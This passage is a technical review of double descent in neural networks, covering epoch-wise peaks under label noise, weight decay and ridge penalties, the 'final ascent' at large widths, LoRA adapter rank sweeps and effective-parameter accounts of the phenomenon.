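In all of these experiments, epoch-wise double descent occurred only with added label noise. With the original labels, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 has a test error peak across widths but not across epochs. The two peaks may therefore have partly different causes.

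Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, measured how much label noise epoch-wise double descent requires. They trained ResNet18s of four widths k on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% wrong labels and ten random seeds per setting. Networks with k = 4 and k = 32 showed little or no epoch-wise peak at any noise level. At k = 64 and k = 92, a peak began to appear at about 2.5% noise. Just above that level, up to 5% at k = 64 and 7.5% at k = 92, test error was lowest at the end of training, but at 10% it was lowest at the first minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues found cases at 10% noise where the end of training was better, but they trained their ResNets with Adam, whereas Stephenson and Lee used stochastic gradient descent. The noise level at which early stopping gives lower error probably depends on the training setup.

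### Features learned at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, explain the epoch-wise curve without EMC. They analyse linear regression with many more examples than features, where the features vary by different amounts. After t steps, a feature with variance v and true coefficient b contributes approximately

vb²(1 − ηv)^(2t) + (s/n)(1 − (1 − ηv)^t)²

to the squared test error, where s is the noise variance. The first term is the part of the feature that the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks over time. The second is the noise that the model has fitted along with the feature, and it grows. Each feature therefore has its own U-shaped curve, and the total error is the sum of these curves plus s.

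In one example with two features, the first has variance 1 and coefficient 1.5, and the second has variance 0.0225 and coefficient 10, so each contributes 2.25 to the variance of the labels. With a step size of 0.05, the model learns the first feature on a scale of 20 steps and the second on a scale of about 890. Test error falls as the model learns the fast feature, rises as it fits noise with that feature, and falls again as it learns the slow one. With a larger step size for the slow feature, the error from each feature reaches its minimum at the same time. This removes the double descent and lowers the minimum test error.

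This model has too few features to interpolate, so the epoch-wise curve can occur without the training error reaching zero. Heckel and Yilmaz also measured the variance of a plain convolutional network and found that it kept increasing during training. Variance rises and then falls as width increases, so the variance explanation of the width peak doesn't carry over to epochs.

They then applied their remedy to deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In the plain convolutional network, the last layer learned much faster than the others. A smaller step size for that layer removed the epoch-wise peak and lowered the best error reached during training. In ResNet18, a smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed the peak.

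*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in a different solvable model. Stephenson and Lee also attribute double descent to useful features that are slow to learn, but their model makes the strong assumption that noise affects only the features that are learned quickly. They tested the idea in two ways on ResNet18.

1. They reduced the training images to their 100 largest principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between images (90% here). The epoch-wise peak vanished, but the test error got worse because the discarded detail was useful.
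2. They stopped training at various epochs and replaced the last layer's weights with an approximate formula for the weights that this layer would reach if it alone trained to the end. The peak vanished at every noise level up to 40%, and the error matched or beat that of ordinary training.

The second result shows that EMC can't predict whether there will be a peak, because the procedure passes through the threshold without one. Stephenson and Lee call this a counterexample to the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues. Strictly, it isn't one, since the hypothesis allows test error to rise near the threshold without requiring it.

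*Two Speeds of Learning* attributes an epoch-wise peak to two changes during training. The features that feed the last layer get worse, and the last layer makes poorer use of them.

A study from January 2026 followed the process for much longer. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. The seven-layer network went through three phases:

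| Epochs | Training labels | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | fits only the correct ones | falls |
| 100 to 7,000 | fits the wrong ones too | rises |
| 7,000 to 100,000 | fits both kinds well | falls |

The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs and eventually fit correct and wrong labels about equally well, but neither showed a second descent. Fitting every label is therefore not enough to bring the loss down again.

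To look for the difference inside the networks, Kubo and colleagues compared the average activity that correctly labelled and mislabelled images of the same class produced in each layer. The two averages drifted apart during training, especially in the later layers. They separated as strongly in the five-layer network as in the seven-layer one, so this separation can't be sufficient for a second descent either. In the seven-layer network, one unit in the second hidden layer also became far more active than the rest at about the time the test loss began to fall. Kubo and colleagues suggest that this unit compresses the common patterns and frees the rest of the network to store wrong labels. They didn't remove the unit to test this, and similar units appeared late in training in the smaller networks without a second descent.

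### More training data

Adding examples lowers the overall curve of test error against width, but it also moves the peak to wider networks because there are more labels to fit. Near the threshold, these effects can cancel out. For plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found a range of widths in which doubling the number of images didn't lower the test error, and a range in which even quadrupling it didn't. Narrower and wider networks both improved with more data.

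Some sizes of Transformer had a higher test loss on translation when trained on 18,000 sentences than when trained on 4,000.

In the linear formulas, too, adding training examples can increase the risk. With 1,000 independent features, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.2, the risk roughly triples from 0.70 with 500 examples to 2.09 with 909, then drops to 0.20 with 2,000.

Shifted and mirrored copies of the images moved the peak to a larger width too, although they bring no new labels.

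### The choice of optimiser

Nakkiran and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with its original labels and no shifted copies of the images. They report a peak in test error across widths with Adam, but none with stochastic gradient descent. The Adam runs had about three times as many steps, so the difference could come from the optimiser or the length of training. Liu and Flanigan's argument implies that the longer runs should have the clearer peak.

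The choice of optimiser seems to matter less with noisy labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports double descent on modular arithmetic with Adam, AdamW (a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately) and the newer optimiser Muon.

### Weight decay and ridge penalties

Weight decay makes it harder to fit wrong labels. In the arithmetic networks, stronger weight decay moved the interpolation threshold to larger widths. Nakkiran and colleagues compared weight decay of 0.0005 with none on plain convolutional networks with 10% label noise. Their summary still lists peaks across widths and epochs with weight decay, so a moderate amount doesn't guarantee a smooth curve.

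They also trained a ResNet18 with 20% label noise and weight decay between 0 and 0.1. Reducing the weight decay affected test error much as widening the network did, with a peak at an intermediate value. Some of the runs were unstable, which makes the plot noisy, and they call the result preliminary.

Theory can say what the best penalty is in linear regression. A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared training error. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, analyse independent, normally distributed features of equal variance. With d features, signal strength r and noise variance s, each direction with singular value a adds

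(rλ²/d + sa²)/(a² + λ)²

to the average risk. Without a penalty this is s/a², which explodes when a is tiny. The expression is smallest at

λ = ds/r,

whatever the value of a, so the same penalty is best for every direction. The contribution then becomes s/(a² + λ), which can't exceed r/d. Take the typical smallest singular value for 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, about 0.03. With r = 1 and s = 0.2, that direction adds about 220 to the risk without a penalty and 0.001 with the best one, which is λ = 200. The best penalty is also proportional to the noise variance, so noisier labels call for a stronger one.

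They proved that with this penalty, an extra training example never raises the expected test error. They also proved that, for models that see a random d-dimensional projection of a larger input, increasing the model size d never raises this error if each size has its own best penalty. Both theorems hold for any finite number of examples and features and for any true coefficients.

These results don't hold for all data. The 2020 paper gives a counterexample in which 98% of examples show only a clean feature and 2% show only a noisy one, with a label of +20 or −20 at random. The same penalty applies to both features. Even when the penalty is tuned, the expected error rises from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. Unpredictable noise accounts for 8 of each figure, so the avoidable part grows by at least 14%. Human labelling mistakes cluster in certain kinds of images,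 so the condition of equal noise everywhere matters in practice.

*Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) notes that, in the standard linear model, the strength of the penalty changes the height of the peak but not its location. In neural networks, weight decay does move the peak, because the threshold there depends on what training can fit. In the solvable network of *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, whether a peak appears seems to depend on the penalty relative to the noise. The formula for λ gives the same kind of dependence, but the analysis of that network could not determine the conditions under which a peak appears.

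The 2020 paper also tested deep, plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. With too little weight decay, or none, the test error had a peak. With the best weight decay for each width, it fell almost steadily as the networks widened. No single value was best at all widths, so removing the peak required a separate search for each width.

### Does the peak matter in practice?

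Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent hardly matters outside research. Practitioners regularise their models and stop training early, which should remove the peak in test error. Large studies of how language models and vision Transformers improve with size generally don't show a peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar still consider double descent a useful test case for general theories, and give the layer-wise step sizes of Heckel and Yilmaz as an example of a useful by-product of studying it.

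With optimal early stopping (choosing the best epoch separately for each network), Nakkiran and colleagues found no peak in test error as width increased, either in their translation models or in plain networks with 10% label noise. They also never saw more data increase test error under those conditions. Liu and Flanigan had to train models 200 to 400 times longer than it took to reach zero training error before the peak reappeared, which would be impractical for a large network.

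But early stopping doesn't always remove the peak. ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels still had a peak in test error across widths when Nakkiran and colleagues picked the best epoch for each width. That case had no added label noise, so it doesn't show whether a peak caused by wrong labels can also survive early stopping.

Early stopping is also harder in practice than in these experiments, which use the test error to choose the epoch. Practitioners have to use held-out data, which often has the same wrong labels as the training set. Uniform noise only rescales the error, so held-out error should still indicate about the right epoch, but held-out loss may not. A rule that stops training once the error has risen for a few epochs will miss a second descent, and so lose accuracy at the intermediate noise levels that Stephenson and Lee identified.

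Very large networks may not need early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs, and added 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. In small or shallow networks, the error on new cats and dogs rose as the networks memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest error after they had fitted every random label, and it barely rose afterwards. The pattern was the same when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

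They also found a solvable model in which this can happen, a kernel method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. One part of the similarity measure learns the shared rule, and the rest lets the model fit individual labels. Depending on the balance between these two parts, it is best to stop either before interpolation or at the end of training. At the boundary between these cases, training to the end gives a lower error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how deep networks arrive at a similar balance.

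These results support the view that people who use very wide networks can ignore the peak in test error, but they don't cover networks near the threshold, where stopping time and weight decay matter most. Studies of large language models that find no peak are weaker evidence for this view, because a model that never comes close to fitting its training data never reaches the threshold.

The peak in test error is more likely to appear when a model is fine-tuned on a small, noisy dataset. In Ma's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and noisy labels, rank 1 was more accurate than rank 64, but rank 1,792 was more accurate than both, so comparing only the two lower ranks would have missed a better option.

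## When more width does not finish the descent

Past the peak, a wider network usually has a lower test loss. But the loss does not always return to its low point before the peak, and with enough wrong labels it rises again at the largest widths. Gu's small MNIST networks were a mild case, where 1,000 hidden units gave about the same loss as five with 60% of the labels redrawn.

### The final ascent

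Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, named the late rise in test loss the "final ascent". They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, and ResNet34s and vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With little noise, test loss followed the usual double descent or simply fell with width. Above a certain noise level, the curve either fell, rose, fell and rose again, or was U-shaped. With either shape, an intermediate width gave the lowest loss.

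The amount of label noise needed to cause a final ascent depends on the size of the training set. With 60% noise and a weight decay of 0.001, Xue and colleagues saw the ascent when they used a twentieth of the data (about 3,000 MNIST or 2,500 CIFAR-10 images), but not when they used half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10.

The kind of label noise also matters. Symmetric noise shuffles the labels of a randomly chosen share of the images. Asymmetric noise relabels trucks as cars, birds as planes and deer as horses, and swaps cats and dogs. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with a weight decay of 0.0005, 30% asymmetric noise caused a final ascent, while 40% symmetric noise did not. This is probably because asymmetric noise labels every mislabeled cat "dog", so "dog" competes with "cat" far more strongly than any single class does when the wrong labels are spread over nine. On CIFAR-100, where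 asymmetric noise moves each label to the next class in a group of related ones, the difference between the two kinds of noise was not obvious.

These conditions help explain why Nakkiran and colleagues saw no final ascent. They used at most 20% label noise, trained mostly on all 50,000 images, and applied no weight decay by default. Xue and colleagues define the final ascent by test loss, which is squared error in some of their experiments, so a final ascent does not necessarily mean that the network misclassifies more images.

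### Why the variance rises again

Xue and colleagues explain the rise using the linear network that Yang and colleagues analysed, with noise added to the labels. The network's first layer is random and fixed, and there are far more training examples than input dimensions. In what follows, u is the number of hidden units per input dimension, and c, the noise-to-sample-size ratio, is the noise variance divided by the number of examples per input dimension.

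The random layer passes on each direction of the input with some strength a. With a ridge penalty ℓ, the fit keeps a share a/(a + ℓ) of whatever the training data contain in that direction, noise as well as signal. The risk is then the average over all directions of

(ℓ/(a + ℓ))² + c(a/(a + ℓ))².

The first term is the signal the fit misses, and the second is the noise it absorbs. As the layer gets wider, a grows roughly in proportion to u while ℓ stays the same, so the first term shrinks to zero and the second grows towards c.

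In Xue and colleagues' decomposition, the bias falls with width, the variance from clean data rises and then falls, and the variance from label noise only rises. When c is large, the total variance therefore rises, falls and rises again. The table applies their formulas to two penalties.

| Hidden units per input dimension (u) | Risk, no noise, ℓ = 0.5 | Risk, c = 0.64, ℓ = 0.05 | Risk, c = 0.64, ℓ = 0.5 |
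|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The widest network has the lowest risk when there is no label noise, but with noise the risk reaches a minimum at a moderate width and then climbs towards 0.64. The stronger penalty lowers the risk at every width, but most at intermediate widths, so the risk rises by more after the minimum.

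The risk climbs because the penalty stays fixed while the network grows. For a very wide network the best penalty is ℓ = ca, which gives a risk of c/(1 + c), or 0.39 here, lower than any risk in the noisy columns. So in this model more width does no harm if the penalty grows with it. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues likewise found that a tuned penalty removes the rise in linear regression.

This calculation never involves interpolation, because there are too many examples for the model to fit. Xue and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with 100 input dimensions and between 20 and 400 examples. With 10,000 hidden units and a small penalty, the noise term was 0.26 times the noise variance for 20 examples, 1.0 for 50, 50 for 100, 1.0 for 200 and 0.33 for 400. Plain least squares on the original 100 inputs gives similar values (0.25, 1, infinity, 1 and 0.33), presumably because a very wide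 random linear layer loses none of its input. As width grows, the noise term can rise or fall toward that limit, depending on the number of examples and the penalty. With 20 examples it rose and then fell, so there was no final ascent.

### Stronger regularisation, steeper rise

Stronger weight decay can produce a final ascent, even though people add it to noisy problems to make wrong labels harder to fit. Xue and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, test loss followed ordinary double descent with a weight decay of 0.0005 but showed a final ascent with 0.001. For this experiment, they split the data into five sets of 10,000 images, trained one network on each, and measured the variance between the networks. As the noise increased, the variance curve changed from a single hump to the rise, fall and second rise that the theory predicts.

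This is not an argument against weight decay. The final ascent gets worse largely because intermediate widths get better, as in the table.

Training methods designed for wrong labels had a similar effect. One of them, early-learning regularisation, keeps a network's answers close to a running average of its earlier ones, which slows the fitting of wrong labels. With this method, the final ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 training set at 40% symmetric noise, whereas Xue and colleagues saw none without it at 60% noise on a fifth of the data. The two experiments also differ in training length and learning rate, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

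### Mislabelled photographs from the web

To test real labelling mistakes, Xue and colleagues used Red Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs in which some images come from web searches that returned the wrong car model. Some links no longer worked, which left noise ratios of about 29% and 71%. The team trained InceptionResNet-v2, a large image classifier. Its width is hard to change, so they varied its density, the share of weights that training can change. They held the other weights, chosen at random, at zero.

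Test loss was lowest at an intermediate density at both noise levels. This is good evidence that a final ascent can happen with natural labeling mistakes, but only weak evidence about width, because density acts differently from width. In the linear theory, reducing the density to a fraction b is equivalent to raising the penalty from ℓ to ℓ/b.

Xue and colleagues also varied width and density together on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As density fell, the best width grew and the loss at that width dropped, so the best networks were wide and very sparse. In a ResNet34 with 50% noise, reducing density reached a lower loss than any weight decay they tried. A practitioner whose widest network does badly on noisy labels can therefore try making it sparser instead of narrower.

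### Two architectures on the same images

The ratio of noise to sample size does not alone determine whether more width finishes the descent. In October 2026, Ma published width sweeps for a ResNet18 and a vision Transformer trained from scratch on the same 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with the same 20% wrong labels. At its largest width, the ResNet's test loss was 0.658 nats below its valley. On 12,500 CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.196 nats below. The results were consistent across all three random seeds on both datasets.

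The Transformer's loss rose by 3.23 nats from valley to peak, then fell by only 0.56. Ma attributes this to the final ascent described by Xue and colleagues, but the numbers fit an unfinished second descent better. The loss was 6.81 nats at width 192 and 6.88 at width 384, a rise only slightly larger than the spread between seeds (about 0.05). The ResNet trained for 160 epochs and the Transformer for 100, so architecture may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

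"Below its own valley" also needs some care, because in all three sweeps the valley is at the narrowest network Ma trained. The ResNet's loss doubles between k = 2 and k = 4 on CIFAR-10, and a finer sweep might find a lower valley, which would make the second descent look less complete.

### Accuracy ceilings

In some networks, test accuracy stops improving with width even though the loss does not rise. In the modular arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, this happened with units that square their input and with GELU units, which were less accurate than the widest ReLU networks. Liu and Lu suggest that symmetric activation functions may leave less freedom to store wrong labels without disturbing the rule, but they did not test this.

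A network may also be unable to fit the wrong labels at any width. For example, a network that uses the same first-layer weights for both numbers in a sum gives the same answer to a + b and b + a, so it cannot fit both if noise has given them different labels. With half of all pairs in the training set and 30% noise, about 51% of the mirrored pairs in the set conflict, so the training error cannot fall below about 13%. Such a network has no interpolation threshold, and its test accuracy showed no steady trend with size. Liu and Lu suggest that choosing the right weight decay may help it more than extra width.

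### Adapter rank as a substitute for width

Ma's main experiments concern fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained network to a small and often noisy dataset. With a LoRA adapter of rank r, a layer computes Wx + BAx, where W is the frozen weight matrix. Training changes only A, which has r rows, and B, which has r columns.

Ma put adapters on the attention layers in the last six blocks of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision Transformer pretrained on a large photo collection, and trained them on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with 20% wrong labels. At r = 144, each adapter has as many trainable weights as ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer. At r = 192, it can make any change to the weights that ordinary fine-tuning could, because each layer takes inputs with 192 dimensions.

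Test loss was lowest at rank 1, at 1.571 nats, compared with 1.709 for a network with no adapter and only a new output layer. The loss peaked at rank 64, 0.53 nats above the minimum. By rank 192 it had fallen by only 6% of that rise, so a sweep that stopped there would have shown a plateau. Ma continued to rank 768, where the loss had fallen by 28% of the rise.

Ma also varied the noise from 10% to 60%. Rank 1 had the lowest loss at every noise level, and the rise to the peak grew steadily as the noise increased. Training accuracy passed 99% between ranks 16 and 24, but the loss peaked at a much higher rank. In the ResNet sweeps, the peak comes at or just before the threshold.

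The next table compares several of Ma's sweeps. The last column divides the fall in loss after the peak by the rise before it, so 100% means the loss fell back to its lowest value before the peak.

| Network and quantity varied | Rise from valley to peak (nats) | Share of the rise undone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 from scratch, width, CIFAR-10 | 2.74 | 107% |
| ResNet18 from scratch, width, CIFAR-100 | 2.91 | 123% |
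| Transformer from scratch, width, CIFAR-100 | 3.23 | 17% |
| DeiT-Tiny, rank, 20% random wrong labels | 0.53 | 28% |
| DeiT-Tiny, rank, human labels | 0.66 | 9% |
| DeiT-Small, rank, 20% random wrong labels | 0.13 | 125% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rank, news articles | 0.06 | 150% |

The human labels come from CIFAR-100N, in which people relabelled the CIFAR-100 images and got about 40% wrong. The peak appears with these real mistakes too. The rise is larger than with random mistakes, but there were twice as many human mistakes, so it does not show that human mistakes do more damage.

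Recalibrating the model's probabilities, which left 83% of the rise in place with noisy labels, removed about half of it with clean ones.

Tuning the learning rate, weight decay and stopping epoch separately for each rank helped more, cutting the rise from 0.53 to 0.16 nats. But the tuning avoided the peak because every run it picked had stopped before fitting all the labels.

Why should rank 1 be so hard to beat? Ma illustrates one reason with a linear model that starts from a nearly correct solution. Suppose the starting solution has risk e, the noise variance is s, and the model has P coefficients and n examples, with P well above n. If training can change every coefficient, the risk becomes

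e(1 − n/P) + s·n/(P − n − 1),

which is lower than e only if e is greater than s·P/(P − n − 1). For 2,000 coefficients and 200 examples, that means e has to exceed 1.11s. A good pretrained network leaves little signal to learn, so the cost of fitting wrong labels outweighs the gain. The formulas of Xu and colleagues for random waves gave much the same rule, with the signal energy in place of e.

The linear model also predicts that a worse starting point lets the second descent finish. Ma tested this by mixing random numbers into the pretrained weights. The rise between rank 4 and the peak grew from 0.46 to 0.76 nats, and no run returned to its starting loss. The linear model plausibly explains why rank 1 does well, but Ma's experiment doesn't support it for badly pretrained networks.

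### What the horizontal axis should count

Ma's adapter experiments also show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how well a network fits its labels or performs on test data. DeiT-Tiny's new output layer has 19,300 trainable parameters for 5,000 images, yet on its own it fits only 67% of the labels. The path that training takes also matters, even when the set of possible networks stays the same. An adapter of rank 192 can reach the same functions as ordinary fine-tuning, but its test loss was about 0.09 nats higher. When Ma fixed A as a matrix with perpendicular rows of equal length and trained only B, the gap shrank to 0.012 nats.

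Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that double descent in classical methods (trees, boosting and linear regression) comes from increasing two kinds of complexity, one after the other, and plotting them on a single axis.

Random forests are the simplest example. Belkin and colleagues added leaves to one tree, then added more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as leaves increased with the number of trees fixed, and only fell as trees were added with the number of leaves fixed. They could move the peak or remove it by switching from leaves to trees earlier. In boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier mistakes, the two quantities were the number of rounds and the number of separate models averaged.

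In linear regression the switch is hidden. Once there are more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution gives the same predictions as a procedure with two steps:

1. Combine the features into n new ones, using only the inputs and ignoring the labels.
2. Fit ordinary least squares to these n features.

Adding features beyond the threshold therefore improves the n combinations of features that the model fits, but doesn't increase the number of fitted coefficients. Curth and colleagues varied the number of fitted combinations and the number of features separately on MNIST with random Fourier features. Test error fell and then rose as they fitted more combinations, and it fell as they added features to build the combinations from. By alternating between the two kinds of increase, they produced several peaks, including some in models that never interpolated.

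To measure complexity on one scale, they use the fact that each of these methods predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, w₁y₁ + … + w_n y_n. The effective number of parameters is then

n × the average of (w₁² + … + w_n²) over a set of inputs.

A model that averages all the labels equally has 1 effective parameter, and one that copies the label of the nearest training example has n, the number of training examples. Least squares with d features has d effective parameters when measured on the training inputs, as long as d is below n. The count can be very different on new inputs. With 1,000 examples and independent features, the formulas for the linear model give 1,000 effective parameters for 500 features, 10,000 for 1,100 features and 250 for 5,000. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the count on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

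If each label has independent noise of variance s, the noise adds s(w₁² + … + w_n²) to the variance of a prediction. The effective number of parameters on new inputs is this noise term of the linear model, multiplied by n/s. Plotting test error against that number therefore compares the error with a rescaled part of itself, which makes the U shape less surprising.

The count doesn't determine the error either. In the linear model with a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.2, 500 and 2,000 features give the same count, but the risks are 0.20 and 0.70. The risk is higher with 2,000 features because the larger model also misses half of the signal.

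Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks and called extending their work to them a promising but non-trivial question. Their result for trees doesn't carry over directly, because Nakkiran and colleagues changed only the width and used the same training recipe on both sides of the peak. There could still be a hidden switch like the one in linear regression, but nobody can find it by inspecting the width axis.

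### Effective parameters in neural networks

Jeffares and colleagues took up the question a year later. They approximated a network's prediction as a weighted sum of its training labels by treating each training step as a linear change to the network's output. With squared loss, that change depends on the gap between the labels and the current predictions, and adding up all the steps gives a weight for each label. The approximation is accurate when the steps are small.

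In the cats-and-dogs experiment, which had a peak without added noise, the effective number of parameters on the training images rose steadily with width. On test images, it rose up to the threshold and then fell as width kept increasing. This is the best direct evidence that a wide network can learn a simpler function for new images than a narrower one at the threshold. Calculating the effective number of parameters takes no test labels, so in principle it could be used to detect a bad width before anyone has labelled a test set.

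The evidence covers only small networks on this two-class task. The method needs the gradients of every training and test example at every step, so it takes a lot of compute for large networks. In a deep network the weights also depend on the labels, so the count no longer equals the noise variance exactly. Computing the count for networks in the final ascent would be an informative next experiment. If Xue and colleagues are right that variance from label noise drives the rise in test error, the count on test images should stop falling there, or even increase.

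### Soft preferences for simple solutions

Wilson agrees that parameter counting is a poor guide but draws a different lesson, arguing that a good model should be able to represent almost anything and merely prefer simple solutions. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias. For example, a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term fits a straight line to data that lie on one, but it can still pass through every point of pure noise.

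Wilson attributes the second descent in deep networks to the number of good solutions. Past the threshold, many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, so the training loss alone doesn't determine which one training finds. Some of these solutions are flat, meaning their loss barely changes when the parameters change slightly. As the network widens, flat solutions take up a growing share of the space, and training is more likely to land on one. They tend to be simpler and to do better on new data.

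The evidence comes from effective dimensionality, the number of directions in parameter space along which the loss curves sharply. In ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100, it rose until the networks fit the training data exactly, then fell along with the test loss. Wilson reports the same pattern in a linear model whose features are noisy copies of the label.

Curth and colleagues object that this kind of measure can't explain double descent in linear regression because it does not fall beyond the threshold. The calculation supports them for independent features of equal variance. With 1,000 examples and a cut-off of 1, the effective dimensionality is about 500 for 500 features, 970 for 1,000 and 999 for 2,000. The measure therefore tracks the second descent in some models but not others.

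Wilson also relies on bounds that limit the test error to the training error plus a term for how far one can compress the trained network. Larger networks can compress better, so the bound can improve with width, but wrong labels limit how good it can get. A network that reproduces every label has to store at least the information in the noise, which is 0.75 nats per label at 15% noise with ten classes. For noisy test labels, the bound on the error is therefore at least √(0.75/2), or 61%, however wide the network is, while a perfect classifier would have an error of 15%. The bound beats random guessing but is too loose to show whether the second descent should end below the valley.

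The final ascent is harder to reconcile with this account, because the widest network should do best if extra width always strengthens the preference for simple solutions. Xue and colleagues tested one version of that idea on small convolutional networks trained to distinguish dogs from aeroplanes. They took the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input and multiplied these factors together, which gives an upper limit on how abruptly the network's output can change. As the networks widened, this product fell with correct labels but rose with 40% label noise.

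By contrast, Gamba and colleagues found that at 20% label noise, the loss around training images became smoother as width increased. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the noise levels differ and an upper limit can rise while the function itself gets smoother. Still, they suggest that the network's preference for simple solutions depends on both its size and how many wrong labels it has to fit.
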